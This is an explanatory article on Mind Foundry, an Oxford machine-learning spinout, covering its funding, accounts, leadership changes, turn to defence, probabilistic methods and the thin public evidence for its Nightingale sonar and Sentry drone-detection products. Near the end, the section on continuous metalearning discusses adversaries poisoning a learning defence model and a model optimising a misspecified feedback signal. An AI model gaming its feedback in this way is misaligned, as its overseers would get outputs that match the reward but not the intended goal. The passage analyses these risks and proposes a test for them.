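# Mind Foundry: an Oxford University spinout for explainable AI in high-stakes uses

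## The company's history, funding and turn to defence

Mind Foundry is a machine-learning company based in Oxford, England. Stephen Roberts and Maike Osborne, both professors of machine learning at the University of Oxford, founded it to sell methods they had developed there. Over its first decade the company offered its software and advice to insurers, authorities that maintain bridges and other public infrastructure, and defence customers. By August 2026 it presented itself only as a defence and national security company. Earlier papers and transcripts list Osborne as Michael Osborne, but recent work, such as Osborne and Barez's *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026), uses her current name.

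Mind Foundry is a spinout, a company formed to commercialise university research, often with the university as a shareholder. Its products use machine-learning models, which are programs that find patterns in example data and use them to make predictions about new cases, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The company aims these models at high-stakes uses, where a wrong output can seriously harm a person or a large population. Arc's *Mind Foundry*, a company profile on a recruitment site, describes this work as decisions that affect individual lives or whole populations. The company also claims to offer explainable AI, which gives reasons for its outputs that the people relying on them can understand and check. Customers who want evidence beyond the supplier's claims need AI assurance, which means measuring and documenting whether an AI system is fit for its purpose, so that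 others can justifiably rely on it.

### Founding and funding

Mind Foundry was incorporated on 20 November 2015, according to Endole's *Mind Foundry Limited*, a commercial summary of filings at the British companies register. It launched publicly in February 2016, when Oxford University Innovation, the university's technology-transfer office, announced £1.2m of seed funding (the first outside money a young company raises) in *Machine learning spinout from Oxford University unlocks big data insights* (2016). The money came from private investors, the University of Oxford Isis Fund and the investment company Oxford Sciences Innovation. The chief executive was David Pool, who had worked in data analytics.

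At that stage, Mind Foundry was a general data analysis business. It was developing software to do work that otherwise took a team of data scientists, and Osborne suggested using it for high-frequency trading, real-time business recommendations and early warning of faults in industrial systems. Companies in energy, finance, engineering and manufacturing had already used the techniques. One was BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, so Mind Foundry's connection with the defence industry is as old as the company. But the announcement did not present defence or insurance as a market.

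Mind Foundry's work in insurance began when Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance (Aioi), a Japanese insurer in the MS&AD group, tested the company's software on data from Aioi's British subsidiary, Insure The Box. Satisfied with the results, Aioi formed a capital and business alliance with Mind Foundry in October 2020. In *英国オックスフォード大学スピンアウト企業 Mind Foundry 社との資本業務提携について* (2020), Aioi said it planned to invest about ¥1 billion, roughly $9.5m at the time. In November Mind Foundry (2020) announced a $13.6m Series A round, the first large round after the seed money. Aioi led it and, if it invested as planned, supplied most of the money. Oxford University, Oxford Sciences Innovation and Parkwalk Advisors, a fund manager that backs university spinouts, also took part.

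The date of the next round, the Series B, is less certain. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Tell When Older Drivers Begin to Suffer Cognitive Decline* (2023) reported it in October 2023 as $22m from Aioi, Parkwalk and the university. In July 2023, the University of Oxford's *OXFORD’S 6th INNOVATION FUND OPENS* (2023) had already described an £18m round, which it called a Series C, as recently closed. Preqin's *Mind Foundry Limited*, a profile in an investment database, lists a Series B of £17.92m in November 2022 and values the company at £121m. The amounts are close enough that all three almost certainly describe the same round, which the company received months before it was publicised.

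Mind Foundry's three publicised rounds total about $37m, counting the seed round as $1.7m. Bloomberg Law gave a total of $44m. The difference of about $7m came in before the Series A. Parkwalk invested an undisclosed amount in November 2017, according to Global Venturing, and made another such investment in April 2019, according to Global University Venturing. In November 2020, Mind Foundry said it had raised $24.4m in total. Subtracting the Series A and the seed round leaves about $9m from investments whose individual sizes remain undisclosed.

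The $24.4m and the $22m add up to $46.4m, slightly more than the reported total, probably because of exchange rates. UK Tech News' *This Oxford University startup wants to bring humans and AI together* (2020) converted the 2020 total to about £18.5m, and *Corporate team advises AI spin out on Series A investment*, from the company's own lawyers, Penningtons Manches Cooper, put it at more than £18m. Adding the £17.9m Series B gives about £36m, or $44m to $45m at the rate implied by the Series B figures. The reported total therefore holds up, although the $9m has no public breakdown. Seedtable, a startup database, lists a $5.93m round in 2019, and StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Mind Foundry raising $6M in June 2020* gives a nearly identical sum for 2020. These may be one investment under two dates, but neither database is reliable enough to settle it.

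### Aioi as investor, customer and partner

As well as investing, Aioi was already a customer in 2020 through the project with its British subsidiary. It planned to make Mind Foundry's platform a core part of its digital strategy across its businesses. By 2023 it was using the company's tools in Japan to look for signs of cognitive decline in older drivers.

The two companies also set up a laboratory, the Aioi R&D Lab - Oxford. Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance (2022) gave its founding date as 15 November 2022 and named Aioi's European subsidiary as a third founder. The University of Oxford's *Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues* listed the lab's research areas as mobility, autonomous driving, the future of insurance, climate and health, and named Roberts and Osborne among the Oxford professors on its advisory board.

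The lab is a separate company. Endole's *Aioi R&D Lab Limited* shows £14.12m in cash at the end of 2024, more than three times what Mind Foundry held, and a turnover of £5.41m. Three companies founded the lab, but it had only two shareholders in October 2025, so at least one founder held no shares in it directly. Endole's summary does not include the shareholders' names, so it is unclear whether Mind Foundry ever owned part of the lab.

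On 30 November 2025 the lab agreed to take over Mind Foundry's AI consulting business. In *英国パートナー会社 Mind Foundry 社の AI 開発コンサルティング事業を譲り受け* (2025), Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance argued that technology and society were changing fast, and that a research lab now had to find and test problems with many kinds of partner and put the solutions to use. It said buying the consulting business would strengthen the lab for that work.

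The deal left Aioi's three roles in different states:

- **Investor:** probably continuing. Preqin's undated profile includes Aioi among the current investors, and there is no report that it has sold its shares.
- **Customer:** doubtful. The consulting work that Aioi might have bought from Mind Foundry now sits in the lab that bears Aioi's name, and by August 2026 Mind Foundry no longer advertised anything for insurers. Aioi may still run software that the company built for it earlier.
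- **Partner in the lab:** unclear. The lab continues, and in December 2025 Aioi still called Mind Foundry its British partner company and the lab's co-founder. Neither description settles whether Mind Foundry has any part in the lab's present work.

### The 2024 accounts and the question of control

The sale of the consulting arm followed a year in which Mind Foundry grew and became much poorer. Endole's summary of the group accounts gives these figures:

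| | 31 December 2024 | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover (full year) | £7.6m | up £1.56m (26%) |
| Employees | 85 | up 13 (18%) |
| Cash | £4.18m | down £3.51m (46%) |
| Total assets | £7.4m | down £5.54m (43%) |
| Total liabilities | £5.51m | up £2.18m (66%) |
| Net assets | £1.9m | down £7.72m (80%) |

Net assets are what a company owns minus what it owes. They fall when it loses money and rise when it sells new shares, so the £7.72m drop suggests a loss of at least about that size, which is more than the year's turnover. Cash fell by less because part of the loss took the form of higher liabilities and a decline in other assets. If cash had kept falling at the 2024 rate, the remaining £4.18m would have lasted about 14 months.

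According to Preqin, Mind Foundry's net loss had already grown from $0.56m in the year to January 2017 to $4.2m in 2020, which is ordinary for a startup that spends investors' money on growth. Preqin also reports a loss of £7.36m for 2023, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. This figure may be unreliable, because Preqin reports revenue of £7.5m for the same year, while Endole's growth figure implies about £6m.

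Mind Foundry has issued new shares since then, on 15 September, 15 October and 3 December 2025 and on 12 January 2026. Investors most likely put in more money, though companies also issue shares when staff exercise options or lenders convert loans. Endole's summary gives the dates but not the number of shares or the price. The accounts for 2025, due by 30 September 2026, should show how much money came in and how selling the consulting business affected turnover. It is unclear whether the company has filed them, because Endole's record dates from January 2026.

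British companies must register any "person with significant control", usually someone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Endole lists 31 shareholders and one such controller for Mind Foundry, but its summary does not name the controller, who need not own a majority. Parkwalk has a say in decisions as a corporate director, but that does not prove it is the controller. In January 2026 the company was seven weeks late with its annual confirmation statement, which updates the register's shareholder information.

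Filings like these are good evidence of dates, board membership and the size of the balance sheet, but not of whether the products work. Endole's summary does not divide turnover by customer or sector, so it is unclear how much the company depended on Aioi, or how much of its income came from defence before it stopped advertising anything else.

### Changes at the top

Four directors left the board during 2025. Brian Mullins, chief executive at the time of both the Series A and the Series B, left on 28 February. Jiro Okochi, a software entrepreneur who had joined the board in October 2024, became chairman and interim chief executive, and left the board on 22 September. Sarah Drinkwater left three days later. Yuichiro Imaizumi resigned on 30 November, the day of the agreement to transfer the consulting business. Endole's record does not link any director to Aioi, and resignation notices give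 no reasons, so the idea that Imaizumi represented Aioi is a guess based on the timing.

Lindsay Chadwick, a corporate lawyer, joined the board on 28 November 2025. She had worked with the venture capital team at Penningtons Manches Cooper, the firm that advised on the Series A, and then helped to set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. In November 2025, the *Leadership Team* page on Mind Foundry's website still listed Okochi as chairman and interim chief executive, and Chadwick as chief operating officer. The page was evidently out of date, because Okochi had left the board two months earlier.

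The May 2026 version of Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* lists Chadwick as chief executive. She probably took over at about the time she joined the board, since LeadIQ's *Mind Foundry Employee Directory*, a sales-contact database, lists a chief executive with the initials L. C. in December 2025. Roberts and Osborne have remained chief science officers throughout these changes, and both were still directors in January 2026, alongside Chadwick, Parkwalk and the investment manager Oliver Mahony.

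### The turn to defence

Mind Foundry narrowed its descriptions of itself over about ten months. In October 2025 its website had a product menu with four headings: defence, civil infrastructure, financial services and consulting. Financial services included fraud detection and a pricing engine, and infrastructure included tools for bridge inspection. Parts of the menu still contained placeholder text, so it may have been a draft, but it matched the company's management structure, which in November had separate general managers for consulting, infrastructure and defence.

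Consulting went to the lab at the end of that month. In January 2026 ADS's *Mind Foundry*, a profile on the website of the British aerospace and defence trade body, described a company working in national security and civil infrastructure and did not mention insurance. A job advertisement from February, Jobijoba's *Maritime lead*, mentioned only defence and national security. The role was to win business from the Navy, the Ministry of Defence and their suppliers. By May the management had changed to match. Al Bowman, a former member of the armed forces who had run the defence business, was chief commercial officer, the company had a director of mission systems, and the general managers for consulting and infrastructure were no longer listed.

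By August 2026, Mind Foundry's public descriptions no longer mentioned infrastructure. Its home page, titled *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, offered two products: Sentry, which combines readings from several sensors, and Nightingale, which helps specialists analyse acoustic signals. The company's revised profile at ADS listed the same two products, with defence and national security as the only market.

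Neither the home page nor the trade-body profile gives a reason for the change, and Aioi's explanation of the consulting deal concerns Aioi's own plans. Money is a plausible motive, since a company with about a year's cash left had good reason to sell one line of business and concentrate on fewer of the others. That would explain why Mind Foundry narrowed its business, but not why it chose defence over infrastructure. It is not known what happened to the bridge-inspection tools and their customers.

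## The methods behind the claim to explainability

Mind Foundry's market has changed more than its account of its technology. Its home page, *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, lists three principles:

- **"First Principles Transparency":** the models report how certain they are, and users can understand how they reach decisions.
- **"Human - AI Collaboration":** people and software combine their different strengths.
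- **"Continuous Metalearning":** models adjust how they learn as conditions change. The company says this also offers protection from the risks of misaligned AI.

These are promises about results, and several techniques could produce each result. The most likely ones come from probabilistic machine learning, the field in which Roberts and Osborne are best known for their work.

### Probability and stated certainty

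Probabilistic models answer with probabilities instead of bare verdicts. They rest on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some data D have arrived:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data.

Suppose a detector sorts 10,000 sonar contacts, of which 100 are real threats. It flags 90% of the real threats and 5% of everything else. That makes 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged contacts are real threats. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15. An operator who knows only that the detector catches 90% of threats could easily assume that a flagged contact is 90% likely to be one.

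Whether a 15% chance justifies a closer look depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, checking a contact with probability p of being real is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above about 4.8%. At 15%, the operator should therefore check every flag. But if the detector wrongly reported 3% for these contacts, an operator following the same rule would ignore all of them and miss 90 threats. The rule works only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches the results. For example, about 70% of the cases given 70% should prove true.

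Calibration alone is not enough. A detector that gave every contact a 1% chance of being real would be perfectly calibrated here but useless, because it would not separate threats from other contacts.

Mind Foundry's *The Intelligent Application of Machine Learning in Defence* says a model "must show its workings and declare its uncertainty". It adds that people often reduce this to an F-score, which combines the share of threats caught with the share of flags that are real. The imaginary detector's F-score of 0.26 measures its performance over all 10,000 contacts but gives no probability for any one of them. Mind Foundry accepts that an F-score needs a good deal of translation before it means anything in practice.

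### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows away from the data. The modeller first chooses a covariance for every pair of points, a number for how strongly the values at the two points tend to vary together. Nearby points usually get a high covariance and distant points a low one. If the mean before any data is 0, the prediction at a new point z is:

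mean(z) = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(z) = c − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here y is the list of observed values, K is the table of covariances between the observed points, and k is the list of covariances between z and each observed point. The variance at z before any data is c, the variance of the measurement noise is σ², and I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each observation separately.

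With a single observation, all of these are ordinary numbers. If the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the observed value is 1, then a point whose covariance with the observed point is 0.8 gets a mean of 0.8 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.64 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² / 1.25 = 0.488. A point with covariance 0 keeps its mean of 0 and its variance of 1, because the observation gives no information about it.

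The variance depends on where the observation lies, not on its value. If the observed value had been 5, the mean would have risen to 3.2 and the variance would have stayed at 0.488. So if the modeller chose the covariances badly, the stated uncertainty will be wrong too, and the only way to find out is to compare the model's predictions with results that were not used to fit it.

Bayesian optimisation means choosing the next costly experiment with a model that weighs expected gain against uncertainty. It usually goes like this:

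1. Run a few experiments, often with random settings, and record a score for each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores, as a cheap stand-in for the real experiment.
3. Rate the untried settings by a rule that rewards both a high predicted score and high uncertainty.
4. Run the experiment with the best rating, add its result to the data and return to step 2.

One common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) to the mean. In the worked case, with a multiple of 1, the point near the observation scores 1.34 and the unexplored point scores 1.00, so the next experiment stays close to the known good result. With a multiple of 3, they score 2.74 and 3.00, so the next experiment tests the unexplored point.

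Mind Foundry sold this method as a web service. Customers sent back a score for each suggested setting and received new suggestions, but the service never received their model or data, according to Mind Foundry's *OPTaaS*. In *Visualising Black Box Optimisation Problems in Machine Learning*, a tutorial, the company used the service to look for the lowest point of a standard test function with two inputs. It began with five random settings and fitted a Gaussian process model to the results. After five results the model looked little like the real function, but after 35 it was much closer, and the suggestions clustered near the lowest points. The tutorial also maps the model's variance, which shows users where the model is uncertain.

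This is good evidence that the company has used the founders' methods in a product. But a customer could use the same service to tune an opaque neural network, and the network would be no easier to understand afterwards.

### First Principles Transparency

Users should be able to see how each part of a system contributes to the output, according to Mind Foundry's *First Principles Transparency*, a glossary entry that traces the idea to Aristotle. The home page adds that models should report their certainty. These are different promises, and people use the word "explanation" for at least three things:

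| Kind of explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | A short decision tree | Ask users to predict its output in new cases |
| An account produced afterwards for an opaque model | SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs | Change the inputs named as important and see whether the output changes as the account implies |
| A calibrated statement of uncertainty | A 15% chance that a contact is real | Compare stated probabilities with results |

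Interpretability and calibration are separate properties. A decision tree can be easy to read but overconfident, while a Gaussian process can be well calibrated without giving an operator any reason for its answer.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation produced afterwards cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the opaque model. The explanation must therefore sometimes be wrong, and users cannot tell when. She also argued that for tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences, careful work usually produces a readable model about as accurate as an opaque one. One of her examples was a short list of rules that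 predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

One reply is that neural networks usually beat models that a person can read on images and audio, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing by itself. For such data, Rudin proposes networks that work in visible steps, for example by comparing part of an image with stored examples. Another reply is that testing can justify trust without any explanation. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors rightly use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, if trials show that they work. A third reply is that some predictions are too complex for naturally explainable models. Mind Foundry (2024) recommended these models for insurance wherever possible, but accepted that insurers need explanations built afterwards when a prediction is too complex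 for them.

Rudin's argument seems strongest for insurance, where the data are mostly tables of meaningful features, and weaker for sonar, which is closer to the company's present work. It also shows a tension in the company's statements. TechRound described Mind Foundry as avoiding architectures that are hard to understand in depth and as critical of explanations added as an afterthought, but the company's insurance advice allows both. Mind Foundry's *What makes a machine learning model trustworthy?* (2023), a summary of work with the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, is more cautious. It says that fully interpretable models are rare in practice, and that models designed to be interpretable are only assumed to give better explanations.

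For defence, the company prefers to divide a problem into steps and give each step a small, explainable model. Engineers can then test each step separately, an advantage over one very large model. But the company overstates its case when it claims that engineers can refine one model without unintended consequences elsewhere. If refining the first model in a chain changes its outputs, every later model receives different inputs, so engineers have to test the whole chain again.

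Mind Foundry's *AI Assurance Explained* states that probabilistic programming, a way of writing software that carries probabilities through a calculation, guarantees "correct uncertainty propagation". The arithmetic is then right given the model's assumptions, but those assumptions may be wrong, and predictions given a 70% probability may not come true 70% of the time. Sentry and Nightingale, the two defence products, probably use probabilistic models, given the founders' research, but the home page does not name their methods or report any measure of calibration.

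### Human - AI Collaboration

Al Bowman, who ran Mind Foundry's defence business, calls the company's approach "AI-in-the-loop". Bowman (2025) argued that AI should add to human abilities in defence and leave judgement and accountability with people. Mind Foundry has also described the approach as inserting machines into human workflows, rather than humans into machine workflows.

The clearest technique behind this is active learning, in which a model selects the cases where an expert's opinion would improve it most. Mind Foundry's *What is Continuously Learning AI?* gives insurance fraud as an example. A suspected fraud can take years to settle, so experts judge some of the model's predictions in the meantime. They review low-confidence predictions because the model was probably trained on few similar cases, and high-confidence ones because a mistake there suggests that the model is unreliable.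 Osborne has also co-written papers on using human experts in Bayesian optimisation, though it is unclear whether the company has used those methods in a product.

The collaboration works if a person with the software does better than either alone, which is a hard standard to meet. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Another meta-analysis it cites found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

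One reason comes from their own experiment, in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the AI's conclusion from each source. Half of each group received written explanations. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, but no better at telling when it was wrong. Their accuracy still improved, which can happen when the advice is usually right.

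Participants followed the AI's advice more when they saw that the photographs and the specifications agreed, even though Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether its sources agreed or not. This is the most important result for sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where. Agreement between real sensors usually carries some information, but two sensors can share a fault or fall for the same decoy. A display that stresses their agreement could then make an operator more confident in a mistake.

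Other recent experiments are no more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. Between the two answers, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right. The statistical uncertainty was large, so explanations may still have had some effect that depended on whether the AI was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

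It may work better to keep the person's judgement separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a system in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. Across decisions by 1,423 people, this was more accurate than giving people explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while independent judgement raised it by three percentage points. The system costs more because disagreements need a second person. It also did worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

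Explanations can help in that kind of task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that all three types of explanation improved people's ability to detect deceptive text. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost no useful information to what the participants already knew. So a sonar specialist may gain little from a display that highlights features they have already noticed.

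The evidence for showing users an AI's confidence is better, provided that the confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls this metacognitive sensitivity. In the study, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation, with help from AIs that differed in accuracy and sensitivity. Greater sensitivity improved people's decisions, and a less accurate AI could help them more than a more accurate one if its sensitivity was higher.

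The formula shows how large the effect could be. A person who is right 70% of the time and knows when to defer is paired with an AI that is right 80% of the time but whose confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Together they would be right about 81% of the time. That rises to about 86% if the AI is right only 75% of the time but its confidence separates them well. Real users will not combine the information so perfectly, but the result still supports reporting uncertainty, the part of Mind Foundry's approach that comes most directly from its founders' research. It gives less support to the idea that showing people the reasons behind an output will improve their decisions.

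None of these experiments tested the company's products. Most used short tasks, and many participants had no special training. Trained operators who use the same system every day may learn when to distrust it.

### Continuous Metalearning

Metalearning means learning how to learn. Mind Foundry (2023) illustrated it with a model that recognises delivery driving and then learns, from a few chosen examples, to recognise driving under the influence.

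The most detailed account of the company's version is Mind Foundry's *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection*, a case study about its work for Aioi's British business. The system described there has four main parts:

- **Drift detection:** checks for changes in the data reaching a model.
- **Few-shot learning:** techniques for learning a new pattern from a small number of labelled examples.
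- **Feature importance:** a display of which inputs matter most, for every version of the model.
- **Audit history:** a record of where each model and its data came from.

Mind Foundry wrote the case study itself. It appears in the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, which warns that inclusion is not an endorsement. OECD's *Continuous Metalearning*, an entry in an international catalogue, links the case study to MOCA, an academic method that uses Bayesian statistics to detect when a task has changed. It gives no evidence that Mind Foundry uses MOCA. An older product page, Mind Foundry's *A Platform for Responsible AI*, describes a "Metalearning Engine" called the Furnace but doesn't name its method. The company documents the general techniques but not the algorithms, so any claim that it uses a specific Bayesian method is a guess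 based on the founders' research.

Adaptation is needed because a detector's flags can become less reliable even if the detector itself doesn't change. Suppose the number of real threats in the sonar example falls from 100 to 20 in every 10,000 contacts. The detector still flags 90% of the threats and 5% of the other contacts, but now only 18 of its 517 flags, or 3.5%, are real threats. That is below the 4.8% at which checking is worthwhile. A system that detected the shift and corrected its probabilities would save the operator a lot of wasted work.

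But adaptation also means that the model in use is no longer the one somebody tested. Retraining adds new behaviour and so needs its own assurance, according to *Model drift and sustaining trust in live operation*, guidance from the consultancy Smith Institute. Mind Foundry agrees that assurance has to keep up with the model, and it warned in 2023 that learning from limited data can make poisoned or wrongly labelled examples more dangerous. If a defence model learns from recent contacts, an adversary could supply such examples to try to teach it that a threatening pattern is harmless.

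This makes the claim about misaligned AI hard to accept as it stands. AI researchers usually call a system misaligned if it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Adaptation does not correct that by itself, because if the feedback rewards the wrong thing, a model that learns better from feedback will become better at the wrong thing. For instance, a fraud model might learn to predict which claims investigators tend to suspect instead of which are fraudulent. Its predictions would match the feedback closely, so a check on its errors might find nothing wrong.

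Mind Foundry's *Continuous Metalearning*, the glossary entry for the term, repeats the claim without evidence. The company may mean something narrower. Its article on continuous learning sets aside AI taking over the world and concentrates on models that go out of date. If "misaligned" means "no longer suited to current conditions", drift detection and retraining offer some protection. Human review could also help with wrong goals, but only if the reviewers can see the problem and have the power to stop an update.

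A fair test would compare a frozen copy of a model with an adapting one on the same data. The testers would introduce real changes in conditions, some false labels and a feedback signal that rewards the wrong result. After each update they would repeat the original safety tests and measure errors and calibration again. There appears to be no published test of this kind.

In the fraud case study, Mind Foundry said it had built the method for models that run in batches, such as hourly or weekly, and that extending it would take more research. Batches leave time to check an update before anyone relies on it. With its move to defence, the company now says it specialises in live streams of mission data, which may leave much less time for such checks. It is unclear whether it has solved that problem.

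## What trials and customer reports show

There appears to be no published independent test of any Mind Foundry product. The public evidence consists of the company's case studies, statements by partners and customers, and official records such as contract notices. The case studies are the weakest evidence, because the company chooses the project and the figures. Partners and customers who confirm a result publicly vouch for it, but they often have a commercial interest too. Official records are reliable on dates, sums and what a supplier agreed to deliver, but rarely cover how well the product worked.

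A case study chosen by the seller cannot show how typical its result is. If a company ran 30 projects and published the ten that went best, those ten would look impressive even if the average project had brought no benefit. *Enhancing pricing models with Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe*, an entry on a case-study website, counts ten Mind Foundry case studies, but the number of projects they came from is not public. Case studies also rarely rule out other causes of an improvement, such as a customer hiring more staff in the same year.

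Independent tests are hard to arrange in defence. Imperial College London found that British defence and security bodies lack the knowledge, staff and infrastructure to carry out AI assurance at scale. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* warns that suppliers may be reluctant to give government customers all the relevant information. Mind Foundry holds an ISO 27001 certificate, according to ADS, but that standard covers how a company protects information, not whether its models are accurate.

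The table compares the two products that Mind Foundry still advertises with three that it no longer does:

| Product | Users | What goes in | What comes out | What people decide | Still advertised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale | Sonar operators | Underwater sound | Tones grouped into signatures, and a priority order for contacts | What a contact is and whether to pursue it | Yes |
| Sentry | Soldiers and command teams | Readings from microphones and other sensors | One picture of the objects nearby | How to respond | Yes |
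| Fraud detection | Insurance investigators | Claims, documents and notes | A fraud score for each claim, with reasons | Whether a claim is fraudulent | No |
| Pricing | Insurers' pricing teams | Insurers' data | Pricing models and checks on their performance | Which models to use | No |
| Windward | Bridge inspectors and owners | Photographs and inspection notes | Maps and measurements of defects | What to repair and when | No |

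### Nightingale

Engines, pumps and propellers turn at regular speeds, so ships and submarines give off steady tones. Sonar operators can use these tones to recognise a vessel, but they have to pick them out from all the other noise in the sea. Nightingale automates part of that work. Mind Foundry's *Acoustic Intelligence with SEA KraitSense* describes these steps:

1. Conventional signal processing turns the sound into a LOFARgram, a chart of frequency over time on which a steady tone appears as a line.
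2. Machine-learning models remove noise from the chart and pick out the tones.
3. The software groups the tones into harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of one frequency, and into signatures of particular components.

For example, tones at 20, 40 and 60 hertz probably come from one machine turning 20 times a second. A tone at 50 hertz does not fit that series, so it probably has another source. An operator can check this reasoning against the lines on the chart, which makes the method easier to explain than one that only outputs the label "submarine". But if the noise-removal model erases a faint tone, later steps cannot recover it, so operators need to see the original chart as well as the cleaned one.

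The main trial used Sonar 2087, the Royal Navy's main sonar for anti-submarine ships, which the French defence company Thales builds. Mind Foundry worked on the trial with Thales and the Ministry of Defence. Nightingale cut the time to triage a contact "from 15 minutes to mere seconds", according to Mind Foundry's case study *Underwater Acoustic Intelligence with Thales*. Mind Foundry's other version of the case study, probably published later, adds the Royal Navy as a partner but replaces the figure with "dramatically reduced" without giving a reason.

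That is the only published figure for time saved. Mind Foundry says accuracy improved too, but there is no published accuracy score, false-alarm rate, or count of the operators or contacts in the trial. Speed means little without accuracy and false-alarm figures, since software that dismissed every contact would also take seconds.

False alarms could cancel out the time saved. An operator who spends 15 minutes on each contact gets through four an hour, while software that takes 15 seconds gets through 240. If nearly all of those were harmless and the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise about 12 false alarms an hour, which would take an operator three hours to check at 15 minutes each. The Navy may have measured the real false-alarm rate and kept it secret, because publishing it could help an adversary judge which submarines the software misses.

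UK Defence Innovation's official account, *ASW Spearhead Enhances Merlin and Sonar Capabilities through Rapid Innovation*, supports the setting of the trial but not its result. It describes a £400m programme that built a separate test platform for Sonar 2087. The platform lets crews try prototypes from outside suppliers and switch back to the original system at once if they need to. Nightingale may have used this platform, but the account does not name Mind Foundry. The programme also ran an exercise called Pallas Dawn to test whether AI could help find submarines, again without published scores.

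Mind Foundry has also run Nightingale on data from KraitSense, a sonar system that the British company SEA makes for smaller ships and uncrewed vessels. The software completed all the steps above, which shows that it can work with more than one sonar, but not how many tones it missed or falsely detected. In April, SEA's *Advancing Underwater Dominance* (2026) called the combination "proven at sea in a relevant operational maritime environment". SEA said it significantly reduces operators' workload, but gave no figures. This is somewhat better evidence than Mind Foundry's case study because a second company vouches for a test at sea, though SEA wants to sell the sonar.

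Mind Foundry's *NIGHTINGALE* quotes an unnamed senior Royal Navy officer who says that sonar operators typically take 14 years to become experts, and that Nightingale helps new operators reach the same level in a fraction of the time. Outsiders cannot check either statement without the officer's name or a definition of "expert".

The Navy could test the claim without waiting 14 years. It could give recordings to which it already knows the answers to experts, new operators using Nightingale and new operators working without it. Those who used Nightingale should then repeat the test with the software switched off, because people can do well with a tool without becoming experts.

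Mind Foundry and its partners describe trials, and none of them says that the Navy has put Nightingale into regular service.

### Sentry

Sentry began as a way to detect drones by sound. *AI-powered Acoustic Intelligence* (2025), a guest article promoting the product on the website of the trade association techUK, describes the method. Microphones pick up the noise of a drone's motors and propellers. Software filters out background noise and compares what remains with a database of known drones to estimate the drone's type, size and location.

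Microphones can detect a drone behind trees or a hill. They can also detect drones that are steered through a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be found by radio detectors. But microphones usually have a shorter range than radar or cameras, and wind, rain and other noise make them less reliable. A new kind of drone may also match nothing in the database until somebody adds a recording of it.

Mind Foundry now sells Sentry as a sensor fusion system. Its *SENTRY* describes fixed versions that use sensors already in place and mobile versions that use devices soldiers already carry. Both combine detections into one continuously updated picture that can feed into a customer's existing command software. This looks more like an expansion than a new product, because the 2025 article already recommended combining microphones with other sensors. The only endorsement of the new version, from an unnamed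 intelligence official at the Ministry of Defence, is still about acoustic detection.

There is no public report of a named customer, trial or result for either version, so it is unclear whether Sentry is in service or on trial. A buyer would want to know how far away it detects a drone in different weather, how many false alarms it raises in a day, and how often it mistakes two drones for one.

### Defence contracts

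The Ministry of Defence paid Mind Foundry for research under a £348,280 contract that ran from December 2021 to November 2022, according to the government's contract register (Contracts Finder, 2022). The contract was titled "Rapid Situational Awareness through AI and Real Time Social Media" (Contracts Finder, *Schedule 1*). The company had to deliver an interim report, a prototype and a final report with a demonstration. The ministry could also pay for testing and trials, but it is unclear whether it did.

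A second notice, from Contracts Finder (2022), records £160,400 for work between July 2022 and July 2023. The purchase order from Dstl (2022), the ministry's science laboratory, names the work "Project Gemini" and lists a design phase, a demonstration of algorithms and a final report. The two contracts total about £509,000.

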